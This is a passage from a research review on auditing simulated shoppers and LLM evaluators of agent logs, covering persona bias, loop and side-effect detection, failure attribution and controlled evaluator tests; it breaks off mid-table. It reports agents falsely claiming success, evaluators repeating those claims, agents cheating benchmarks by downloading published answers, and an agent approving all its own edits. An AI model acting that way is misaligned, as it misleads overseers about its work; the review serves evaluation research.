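The agents without personas had more operational problems. Among those whose outcome differed between themes, 13.25% failed to add a product, compared with 5.28% in the standard version. Castelo and colleagues conclude that the results depended on whether these agents "stumble through navigation successfully". They attribute the remaining correlation of 0.27 to theme changes that happened to affect navigation.

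If this explanation is right, failures can produce some agreement with human shoppers even when agents never evaluate the products. That agreement would not always be spurious, because a menu that confuses agents may also confuse people. But the explanation is untested, and the correlation is uncertain. If each shop counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.27 across 20 shops has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6.

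The May study found no such remainder. Agents with a shopping intent but no behavioral profile reached 44% alignment and a correlation of 0.02, and agents who knew only which product to look for reached 51% and −0.14. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues had changed the intents. They had previously assigned some agents to buy and others to browse, but for this study they gave all agents with an intent the same guidance: to research the options, put off buying by default, and add a product only if it clearly suited the persona and the store inspired enough confidence.

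The May instructions allow any agent to buy, so an evaluator should no longer treat a purchase alone as a sign of an intent mismatch. The evaluator has to judge whether the product suited the persona and whether the store gave the agent enough reason for confidence.

### A persona trait that inflates satisfaction

A study of recommender systems provides a clearer case of inflation. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) examines Agent4Rec and SimUSER, two simulators in which a language model plays someone browsing recommended movies or CDs. The simulated user sees the items page by page, chooses some of them and decides after each page whether to continue. The user's persona describes their tastes and includes an activity trait, which should determine only how long they browse.

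The researchers took users with low activity, changed the trait to high and left their tastes alone. Each user received a list of 20 items on five pages, with the most suitable items first. The lists mixed items that a recommender had ranked near the top for that user with items it had ranked near the bottom. At a ratio of 1:1, half the items were suitable, and at 1:9 only two of the 20 were. The movie results for these two ratios were as follows:

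| Simulator | Suitable : unsuitable | Pages viewed, low → high activity | Satisfaction, low → high activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | 1:1 | 1.00 → 3.10 | 3.18 → 7.44 |
| Agent4Rec | 1:9 | 1.00 → 3.89 | 3.06 → 6.51 |
| SimUSER | 1:1 | 4.44 → 4.97 | 4.85 → 7.12 |
| SimUSER | 1:9 | 2.02 → 4.99 | 3.89 → 6.03 |

In Agent4Rec, highly active users were about twice as satisfied with a list of mostly unsuitable movies (6.51) as less active users were with a much better list (3.18). The results for CDs were similar. Kim and colleagues also compared each persona's text with the descriptions of the items the user chose, and found that at the same page depth, highly active users chose items that fit their personas less well.

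Two further analyses support the claim that something had gone wrong. Changing either of two preference traits moved average satisfaction by less than one point, while changing activity moved it by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the 1:1 lists. In the real rating data behind the simulations, more active people gave lower average ratings, though the relationship was clear for movies (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of −0.37) and very weak for CDs (−0.07).

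Kim and colleagues argue that satisfaction rises because the simulator views more pages. Page views cannot fully explain the rise, since SimUSER's satisfaction with the 1:1 movie lists rose by more than two points while the number of pages viewed barely changed. The word "active" in the prompt may also lead the model to give higher ratings.

#### What the inflation would do to an A/B test

A distortion that raises a metric equally in both arms of an A/B test cancels out. The movie results suggest that much of this distortion would cancel out, because the trait raised the scores without hiding the difference between a better and a worse list. Agent4Rec's satisfaction score was higher for the 1:1 list than for the 1:9 list, by 0.12 points with low-activity users and 0.93 points with high-activity users. For SimUSER, the gaps were 0.96 and 1.09 points.

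A spurious gain could still arise if one arm had more active users than the other, or if one version of a site led agents to browse longer and they reported greater satisfaction for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues did not test either situation or compare the simulators' satisfaction scores with those of real users. Their study therefore shows that a persona trait can inflate a metric, but not that it can inflate agreement with people.

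#### The remedy

The remedy, called PQA, gives the simulator an explicit standard for judging a page. PQA takes the five most common categories in a user's history and calculates how many of them an item contained on average, giving recent sessions more weight. This number, *μ*ᵤ, is the user's usual standard. PQA calculates the same average for each new page and divides it by *μ*ᵤ. For movies, it labels the page "above" if the ratio is 1.0 or more, "normal" if it is between 0.7 and 1.0, and "below" if it is lower.

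The simulator must form an impression of the page before it considers the user's activity. It then decides whether to continue based on the label, the activity trait and accumulated fatigue. After a page labeled "above" it must view at least one more, and after two consecutive pages labeled "below" it must leave, however active the user is.

With PQA, highly active users browsed fewer poor pages and their satisfaction rose less. Part of this follows from the rules, which make the simulator leave after two poor pages. A more independent test trained a recommender on the simulated choices and tested it on real users' choices. PQA improved the recommender's NDCG@5, a ranking score between 0 and 1, in every comparison, but the gains for highly active users were only 0.0005 to 0.018. The evidence that PQA makes their simulated choices more realistic is therefore modest.

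#### Would an audit have caught it?

An audit for loops would have missed this problem because every page contained new items, so the simulated users were not repeating themselves without learning anything. They also attempted only available actions and followed their instructions by browsing for a long time.

An evaluator might have noticed the fault if it had compared each chosen item with the user's tastes, but one unlikely movie is weak evidence, since people sometimes watch things outside their usual categories. The pattern became clear only when Kim and colleagues ran the same users twice with a single trait changed. Anyone running simulated A/B tests can likewise change one trait that should not affect a metric and check whether the metric moves. SimGym's personas include a comparable trait, exploration depth, but neither SimGym paper reports varying it alone.

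### Simulated users compared with people

Simulated users can also differ from real ones in sessions with no obvious fault, and measuring those differences requires human data. Other work on simulated A/B tests offers little of it. AgentA/B is an earlier framework that runs such tests with persona-based agents. According to Castelo and colleagues, it does not report whether its agents predict how a change affects people. Li and colleagues describe another system, SimAB, as working from static screenshots. Its agents therefore cannot get stuck in navigation loops, but they can still contradict their personas.

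#### Digital twins of shoppers

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, compared individual shoppers with agents made to resemble them. They asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's conversational shopping assistant. They then gave each person's demographic details, shopping habits and personality traits to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had it repeat the tasks.

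The agents and people exchanged about the same number of messages with Rufus (2.1 and 1.9 per session), and their opening messages were moderately similar. After that, the agents clicked on more recommended products than people did (1.9 compared with 1.2) and followed up more of the questions that Rufus suggested (0.78 compared with 0.13). The average similarity between a person's sequence of actions and the matching agent's was 0.11, where 1 means identical. Only one pair in 80 (1.3%) chose the same product.

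Sun and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.9 for the decision whether to buy. F1 combines precision and recall, and it reaches 1 when every predicted purchase is correct and none is missed. The result is not very informative here because all the human participants bought something, so an agent that always bought would have scored 1.

The paper's method has no step for finding loops or abandoned goals in the agents' logs. This omission matters because the paper reports in one place that the agents added a product in 76 of 80 sessions, and in another that they did so in every session. If the lower number is correct, a log review could have shown whether the agents in the other four sessions deliberately declined to buy or failed.

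Given the low similarity between paths, an evaluator should not treat a session as faulty just because a person would have taken another route. People given the same task may also take very different routes, but Sun and colleagues do not measure how similar two people's sessions are.

#### Customers who are too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an airline or retail agent for help. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, served 31 language-model simulators and 451 people playing the same customer roles on 165 tasks.

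The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the user. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators making the agent's work easier. As the simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave just a name and ZIP code, could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished the task in three turns.

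None of this is the kind of fault that SimGym's evaluator flags. A simulated customer who is courteous and provides all the relevant details follows the assigned intent well, and an audit might rate that session higher than the human one. Yet such sessions can raise the success rate, just as spurious gains do. The study does not establish whether two agents in an A/B test would benefit equally from an easy customer, so it is unclear how much these sessions would distort the comparison.

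Real faults lowered the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators specially trained to imitate users or human behavior than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. If a simulator is both confused in this way and too cooperative, the two errors could offset each other and produce a success rate close to the rate with people. Removing only the confused sessions would then move the result further from that rate.

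Prompting the simulator to sound more human did not solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% measured in people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human share of 6%. The simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index from 0 to 100.

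#### Auditing the human sessions

The human participants could also abandon their roles, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 score each session on how well the person had followed the task and character instructions and how carefully they had answered the survey afterward. The researchers kept only the sessions that passed.

To check GPT-5's reviews, one researcher independently labeled 51 sessions and found 11 that should fail. GPT-5 rejected 9 of those 11 and 6 of the 40 sound sessions, giving it a recall of 82%, a precision of 60% and a specificity of 85%. The recall is very uncertain because only 11 sessions were faulty.

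Two in five rejected sessions in this sample were sound. If GPT-5 tended to reject people who were terse or uncooperative, the filter removed some of the behavior that distinguishes people from simulators, and the true gap could be larger than reported. Comparing the agent's success rate in rejected and accepted sessions would help show whether the filter shifted the human baseline of 63.6%.

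## Accuracy against expert-labelled transcripts

Other researchers have tested evaluators on many more labeled logs than the 51 in Zhou and colleagues' check. Experts read each log and record the faults they find, an evaluator does the same, and the researchers compare the results. If the expert labels are correct, the comparison gives the evaluator's recall, precision and specificity.

Evaluators are fairly good at detecting whether a session contains a loop. They are much worse at identifying the step that caused a failure, and there is very little evidence on how well they detect out-of-stock attempts or intent mismatches.

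### AgentRewardBench

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested evaluators on 1,302 logs of agents using websites. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and attempted 351 tasks on shops, forums, maps, business software and the open web. They clicked through pages much as SimGym's agents do, but they were carrying out a user's request rather than playing a shopper in an experiment.

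Six researchers who work on web agents labeled the logs. For each one they answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it perform unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects?
- Did it loop through a sequence of actions that made no progress toward the goal?

The experts saw every screenshot and action along with the agent's reasoning, could open the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough, and discussed ambiguous cases until the answer was clear. To measure consistency, a second person labelled one agent's logs on one group of tasks, and the two agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. Lù and colleagues give no such figure for loops or side effects, so some of the evaluators' apparent errors on those questions may be cases where two experts would also have disagreed.

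The evaluator received the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, the address of the page at each step, and the final page as either an accessibility tree or a screenshot. It did not receive the contents of the intermediate pages. It answered all the questions in a single reply. The results below come from 1,106 of the logs, because the team set the other 196 aside for development.

#### Loops

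Several evaluators found nearly all the loops. The table gives their results when they received the final page as an accessibility tree. The paper does not report specificity, but this can be calculated from the other figures, which imply that 584 of the 1,106 logs contained a loop.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Specificity (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 96.9% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 94.9% | 78% |
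| Llama 3.3 | 80.1% | 91.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 72.6% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 46.4% | 86% |

GPT-4o missed about 18 of the 584 loops but flagged about 138 of the 522 logs that had none. Its precision looks respectable because loops were common enough that an evaluator that flagged every log would have had a precision of 53%. In a simulation of 600 sessions, 60 of which contain a loop, an evaluator with GPT-4o's recall and specificity would flag about 58 sessions with a loop and 143 without one, for a precision of 29%.

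The results also varied with the websites. These are GPT-4o's figures for each of the five sets of tasks, again with the last column and the share of logs with a loop derived from the published percentages:

| Tasks | Logs with a loop | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ (multi-step office work) | 78% | 85.6% | 98.5% | 41% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 46% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 62% |
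| VisualWebArena (shop, classifieds and others, with images) | 46% | 75.2% | 98.4% | 73% |
| WebArena (shop, forum, maps and others) | 37% | 82.9% | 93.9% | 89% |
| WorkArena (basic office work) | 34% | 70.4% | 86.4% | 81% |

GPT-4o had its highest precision on WorkArena++, even though it wrongly flagged more than half of the few sound logs there. Anyone choosing an evaluator for a more reliable agent should therefore check specificity first.

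WebArena is probably the best guide to auditing a store, since it includes a shop and its administration pages. If GPT-4o had the same error rates as on WebArena and 10% of sessions contained loops, about 48% of its flags would be correct. The evaluators date from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model may well do better.

#### More information, lower recall

Lù and colleagues also varied what GPT-4o mini received about the final page, but always gave it the agent's actions and reasoning.

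| Final page supplied as | Precision | Recall | Logs flagged (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 59.1% | 442 |
| Accessibility tree | 78.6% | 46.4% | 345 |
| Screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% | 117 |
| Both | 92.5% | 16.8% | 106 |

Without the final page, GPT-4o mini found about three in five loops, and roughly one flag in five was wrong. With the accessibility tree, it missed more loops and its flags were no more reliable. With a screenshot, 92% of its flags were correct, but it missed more than four in five loops. A researcher who opened only the flagged sessions might conclude that the audit worked well.

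Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the model. This is plausible, because a loop is visible in the sequence of actions and the final page adds a lot of irrelevant material. An ordinary-looking final page may also have raised the model's threshold for reporting a problem, which would explain the sharp drop in flags. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The effect may be limited to weaker models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recall of 94–97% with either the tree or the screenshot, although nobody tested them without the page. The result also doesn't justify withholding pages from an evaluator in general, because no version included the intermediate pages, which an evaluator needs to tell ordinary paging from a loop.

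#### Side effects

The evaluators did far worse on side effects. One of the paper's examples of a side effect is an agent buying several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. In a simulated shopper, this would be an intent mismatch. Only 72 of the 1,106 logs (6.5%) contained a side effect. Across the four versions of its input, GPT-4o mini's precision was between 6.5% and 7.2%, about the same as flagging logs at random.

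GPT-4o found 66 of the 72 side effects, but only because it flagged more than three-quarters of all logs, and just 7.7% of its flags were correct. The most precise evaluator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a screenshot, found 44.4% of the side effects, and 14.1% of its flags were correct.

The difficulty was partly that side effects were rare, but the wording of the question probably contributed. The question covers unnecessary actions that "could" lead to side effects, which an evaluator might take to include any needless click. The same model reading the same logs was useful for detecting one fault and nearly useless for another, so an audit needs a separate accuracy figure for each fault it reports.

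#### Believing the agent

Lù and colleagues then read through cases in which GPT-4o misjudged whether an agent succeeded. They do not count the types of error, but in several examples GPT-4o accepted the agent's mistaken description of the page. In one, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the one in the second row. GPT-4o, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim and judged the session successful.

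In another example, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, although the page showed no filter. The evaluator again repeated the agent's claim.

Other errors came from details of the task. One agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the evaluator wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent found the driving time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The evaluator overlooked this report because the answer had been on the screen.

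These errors matter most for agents that omit their goal, because such an agent often ends by declaring its task complete. Experts judged that about 30% of the sessions GPT-4o marked as successful had failed. An evaluator that relies on the agent's closing statement would pass many sessions in which a simulated shopper gave up early.

The benchmarks' usual rule-based scoring scripts made the opposite error, marking as successful only 55.9% of the sessions that the experts considered successful. One script required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name.

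### Sorting failures into types

The questions in AgentRewardBench are broad. MAST, a taxonomy of agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, makes finer distinctions. It has 14 failure modes, which its creators derived from the logs of systems in which several agents work together. Three of the modes resemble faults in simulated shopping. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the taxonomy to study agents that conduct investigations, describes them as follows:

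- Step repetition: the agent repeats earlier steps without progress.
- Task derailment: the agent deviates from its assigned task.
- Premature termination: the agent stops before completing the task.

When three of MAST's creators independently labeled 15 logs, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two labelers agree in a share *p*ₒ of cases and would agree in a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

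κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

MAST also includes a language-model annotator, which matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 74% of cases, probably because most failure modes are absent from most logs. The 94% is therefore less impressive than it looks, though a kappa of 0.77 is still good.

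*Ask Your Advisor* used the taxonomy to classify failed sessions of coding and customer-service agents. A manual check of 40 logs agreed with the model's main label in 35 of them (87.5%), with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 95%. The paper included this check because the model that assigned the labels belonged to the same family as one of the models being studied, and might have judged that model too leniently.

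Both figures combine all the failure modes. An annotator could achieve both while recognizing repetition reliably and derailment badly, so they can't replace a separate figure for each failure mode.

A session correctly labelled as repetitive has not necessarily failed. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, step repetition was the most common failure mode, but with Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 71% of successful logs and 59% of failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition is a normal part of exploring. But in Chen and colleagues' tool-use puzzles, looping runs failed more often than others. How repetition relates to failure therefore depends on the task, so a team auditing simulated shoppers would have to measure it in its own sessions.

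### Finding the step that went wrong

An audit record is much easier to check if it cites the right steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find those steps. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which a team of agents tries to answer a question. One agent might browse the web, for example, while another reads files. The model has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred.

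The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if session *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, let the session continue properly from there, and call the result *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾. The error at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Mistakes that the agent recovers from, such as a wrong click that it corrects at the next step, do not qualify.

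The three expert annotators had to judge what would have happened with corrected actions, because nobody reran the sessions to find out. They spent about 84 hours on the labelling, or 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs for errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the error. They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the question the agents had been given. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the exact step where the error occurred.

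| Method | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Longer logs, answer given | Longer logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The short logs had at most 10 steps and came from automatically generated teams. The longer ones had 5 to 130 steps and came from a single hand-built system. Every method's accuracy fell almost to zero on logs of more than about 90 steps.

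SimGym's sessions average just under twelve steps, so the short logs are the closer comparison. A simulated shopper's task also has no correct answer that an evaluator could use. On short logs, without a correct answer, all three methods did worse than picking a step at random.

Reading the whole log had the highest average accuracy for identifying the responsible agent, at 53.5%, but was poor for finding the exact step. The step-by-step method had the highest average for finding the step, at 14.2%. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models designed for longer reasoning, did not consistently improve on GPT-4o.

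The evaluators score higher when a prediction only has to fall near the labelled step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, writes this standard as |*t̂* − *t*\*| ≤ *δ*, where *t̂* is the predicted step, *t*\* the labelled one and *δ* the permitted distance. In Who&When's longer logs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of cases when it read the whole log. That would help someone searching a log of 100 steps, but a window of five steps on either side covers most of a typical SimGym session.

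The totals were also more accurate than the individual verdicts. In the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. So an evaluator that often picks the wrong step in a single session may still show which part of a system needs work.

#### Newer models

Later systems have raised these scores. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to narrow the search for the error. In its best configuration, it identified the exact step in 46.0% of the short logs and 29.1% of the longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 without this method reached 38.8% and 18.9%, so much of the improvement over GPT-4o may come from the better model.

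*ReCast* (2026) gives an indication of what current models can do, although it measures their agreement with each other, not their accuracy. It used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed logs. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 logs (51%), and two of the three agreed in another 346 (23%). People reviewed the remaining 384.

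If each log has only one correct answer, at least one of these models must have been wrong in many of the disputed logs. Agreement doesn't prove that the models were right either, since all three might accept the same false statement from an agent, as GPT-4o did in AgentRewardBench.

Who&When also differs from an audit because it contains only failed sessions. The evaluator knows that each session contains an error, so it cannot raise a false alarm about a sound one. The successor dataset, Who&When Pro, is far larger, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes it as 12,000 failed logs. An auditor of simulated shoppers would mostly read sound sessions, and step-level accuracy on failed sessions does not measure how many sound sessions it would flag.

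### How much people agree

Low scores on step-level benchmarks are partly due to disagreement among human annotators. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three annotators mark the steps that contributed to each failure and kept all their answers instead of settling on one. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

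These shares can be used to estimate how accurate one annotator would be if scored as an evaluator. For every 100 steps that at least one annotator marked, the average annotator marked about 53, and two annotators both marked about 25 on average. A human expert scored against a colleague's labels would therefore have a precision and recall of only about 48%.

Annotators agreed much more often in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three people with software experience each chose the earliest point in a failed log at which someone could usefully intervene. All three chose exactly the same point in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. They agreed less on the main type of failure, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.62 across four categories.

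The instructions may explain much of this difference. The annotators in *Repair or Resample?* practiced on labeled examples, worked from shared written guidance and had to select a single point, whereas those in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* could mark several steps. The two studies also used different logs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a team that wants reliable audit labels would do well to train its annotators on examples and ask them to mark the first step of each fault.

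#### Which faults are easier to judge

Agreement also depends on the type of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 logs of agents doing scientific research, and three experts independently labeled 50 of them. The experts found it easier to judge failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than failures that required them to assess how well the agent was thinking. The paper treats its findings about the second type as less certain.

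Experts who have the stock record should also find it easier to agree on whether a shopper tried to buy an out-of-stock item than on whether a price-conscious shopper chose an expensive shoe too quickly.

People differ on what counts as repetition, even though it sounds like a concrete fault. *ARBOR* (2026) looks for repetition in the written reasoning of models solving puzzles. It showed one annotator 45 steps that restated earlier content, and the annotator considered only 21 of them repetition: 5 of the 20 that restated the puzzle's given facts, and 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own earlier results.

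Simulated shoppers also restate their assignment, for example by writing "I am looking for running shoes" before each action. An evaluator's instructions should specify that this repetition is not a loop if the actions make progress.

Models also disagree about boundaries. *MASIF* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro flag failures at each step in 1,828 logs, then had GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro repeat the work on a sample of 90. The models differed mainly over how finely to divide the failures and where each one began and ended, and less over errors explicit in the log. One evaluator could count six identical clicks as one loop, and another could count them as two. Counting the sessions that contain a loop, rather than the loops themselves, avoids this problem.

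### Intent mismatches and out-of-stock attempts

The evidence on intent mismatches comes mostly from conversations. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to detect ten kinds of behavior, such as repetition, interruption and contradiction, in meetings and debates. They wanted to compare simulated conversations with human ones, which contain plenty of such behavior.

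They did check o4-mini against people. Five annotators labeled 1,080 turns in 36 conversations, some of them human and some simulated by GPT-4.1. For each behavior, Kamoi and colleagues counted the turns that each labeler had flagged in every conversation and compared the counts using Spearman's ρ, which measures whether two labelers rank the conversations in the same order. These are the four behaviors most relevant to shopping sessions:

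| Behavior | ρ between people | ρ between people and o4-mini | Turns flagged by people (average) | Turns flagged by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.37 | 0.61 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Off topic | 0.42 | 0.48 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Unclear intent | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 42 |

The results for repetition fit those from AgentRewardBench. In both, the evaluator was useful but flagged somewhat more than people did. However, agreement on the number of flagged turns is a weaker measure than precision or recall, because two labelers who each flag three turns in a conversation agree perfectly even if they chose different turns.

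Logical contradiction is the category closest to a breach of persona, because it includes statements that conflict with the description of the speaker. o4-mini's counts had almost no relationship with the human counts. But people flagged only about six such turns each and hardly agreed with one another, so their labels are not enough to judge whether o4-mini can detect contradictions.

"Unclear intent" here refers to vague remarks, such as answering "maybe" to a yes-or-no question, not to behavior that contradicts an assigned intent. The figures are still useful because o4-mini flagged more than four times as many turns as the average person. Even if it had found every turn that a typical annotator flagged, at most 23% of its flags would have matched that annotator's. The correlation of 0.67 doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the conversations.

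None of these studies measures how accurately an evaluator detects when a simulated shopper departs from its assigned intent. The closest result is Zhou and colleagues' check of GPT-5, but it concerned people playing a role, who may drift from it in different ways than agents do.

These studies give no accuracy figure for identifying attempts to buy out-of-stock items. AgentRewardBench would count some of these attempts as loops, since one of its examples of a loop is an agent repeatedly clicking a disabled button, but it has no label for a single attempt.

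This gap is fairly cheap to close, because a researcher could compare the evaluator's flags with the store's stock records without having anyone read the logs. Intent mismatches need human labels, and many of them. If recall is around 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way at 95% confidence takes about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

faulty sessions. If 5% of sessions contain a mismatch, finding 61 of them in a random sample means reading more than 1,200 logs, which at five minutes each is about 100 hours of work.

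## Controlled tests of the evaluator

Comparing an evaluator with expert labels shows how often it is wrong. To learn what would make it more accurate, researchers can run it on the same logs and change one thing about it, such as the evidence it receives, the model it runs on or the wording of its instructions. In most of these experiments the evaluator checks for cheating or false claims of success, and in some it only gives ratings, so the results apply better to some faults of simulated shoppers than to others.

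### Evidence missing from the log

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) tested whether a language model can tell from a log that an agent cheated on a benchmark by gaining its score without doing the task as intended. In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent solved it from the supplied data and another downloaded the published answers and converted them to the required format, but both received the same reward.

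The model received the task description, the agent's log and the score, and answered yes or no to whether the agent had cheated. The team sampled cheating and honest runs from 26 tasks (the error rates imply 40 of each) and ran the test three times. Accuracy averaged 36.4%. Based on the majority answer from the three attempts, the model missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

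A model that lacked information and had to guess should have been right about half the time. Over 80 runs, guessing would produce a result this poor only about 1% of the time, so something in the logs probably misled the model.

The people who labeled the runs had much more evidence than the logs provide. They could read the scoring program's code, which shows which kinds of tampering would affect the score, and the records of how each score came about. They could also check the task's configuration to see whether the agent could access forbidden material. A log shows what the agent attempted, but often not whether the attempt was forbidden or had any effect.

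The full BenchShield system, which collects such records while the agent works, reached 96% accuracy. The difference from 36.4% overstates what the records add, because the system also used fixed checks and six specialized auditors, and the team tested it on a different set of 144 runs. It gave no verdict on 18 of these, and counting them as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%.

These results have little bearing on loops, because the evidence for a loop is the log itself, and GPT-4o found nearly all the loops in AgentRewardBench. The BenchShield result is more relevant to out-of-stock attempts, which often leave ambiguous logs. It is less relevant to intent mismatches, because the auditor can give the evaluator the assigned intent, but it still partly applies because the log may not show whether a rejected product was unsuitable.

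Evaluators of phone-app agents have similar difficulties. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), they can overlook a completed task because some changes, such as a deleted database entry, never appear on the screen. They can also overlook one because they rely too heavily on the final screenshot and don't use the evidence in the earlier steps.

### Evaluators with access to the result

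*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared evaluators with different access to the outcome. An agent repeatedly edited the signup pages of a web app, trying to increase signups. A program simulated visitors and calculated signups from features such as page size and the number of steps. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

In one setup, the agent itself decided whether to keep each edit. In another, a stronger model decided after reading the full files, a comparison with the previous version, and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject any edit that lacked evidence. In the third, the system kept an edit only if simulated signups rose. Each setup ran three times, with six edits per run.

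| Evaluator | Unhelpful edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Unhelpful share of accepted edits | Final signups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 100% | 100% | 56% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 40% | 63% | 44% | 86.7 |
| Simulated signup count | 0% | 100% | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that every edit was an improvement, so its verdict could not separate good edits from bad ones. The results in the last row are perfect by design, because the signup count used there also defines an improvement. In the middle row, the stronger model did better than the agent's own verdict but still made many errors in both directions, although 40% here is only 4 edits out of 10.

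Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success was visible in the files. The pages had to meet five requirements, such as including an email field and having between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted only edits that helped, while half of the edits accepted on the agent's own verdict still achieved nothing. This supports the explanation that the stronger model had previously lacked evidence rather than ability.

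The signup task was a harsh test because no one could work out the simulator's formula from reading the pages. The stronger model rejected one edit that removed email verification, on the grounds that it would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted this as an error, but many people would have made the same decision.

In a simulated A/B test of a shop, cart and stock records can serve for out-of-stock attempts the same purpose as the signup count, but nothing comparable exists for intent mismatches.

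### Evidence the evaluator does not use

More evidence helps only if the evaluator uses it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told a customer a refund or booking had gone through when the database showed it had not. A simulated shopper that declares its task complete without having looked for the product would make a similar false claim.

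Five models read the logs under several prompts. Advani measured their accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives a randomly chosen faulty session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Evaluator | Basic prompt | Closing message removed | Checklist | Agent's text removed | Step by step | Full task specification |
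|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
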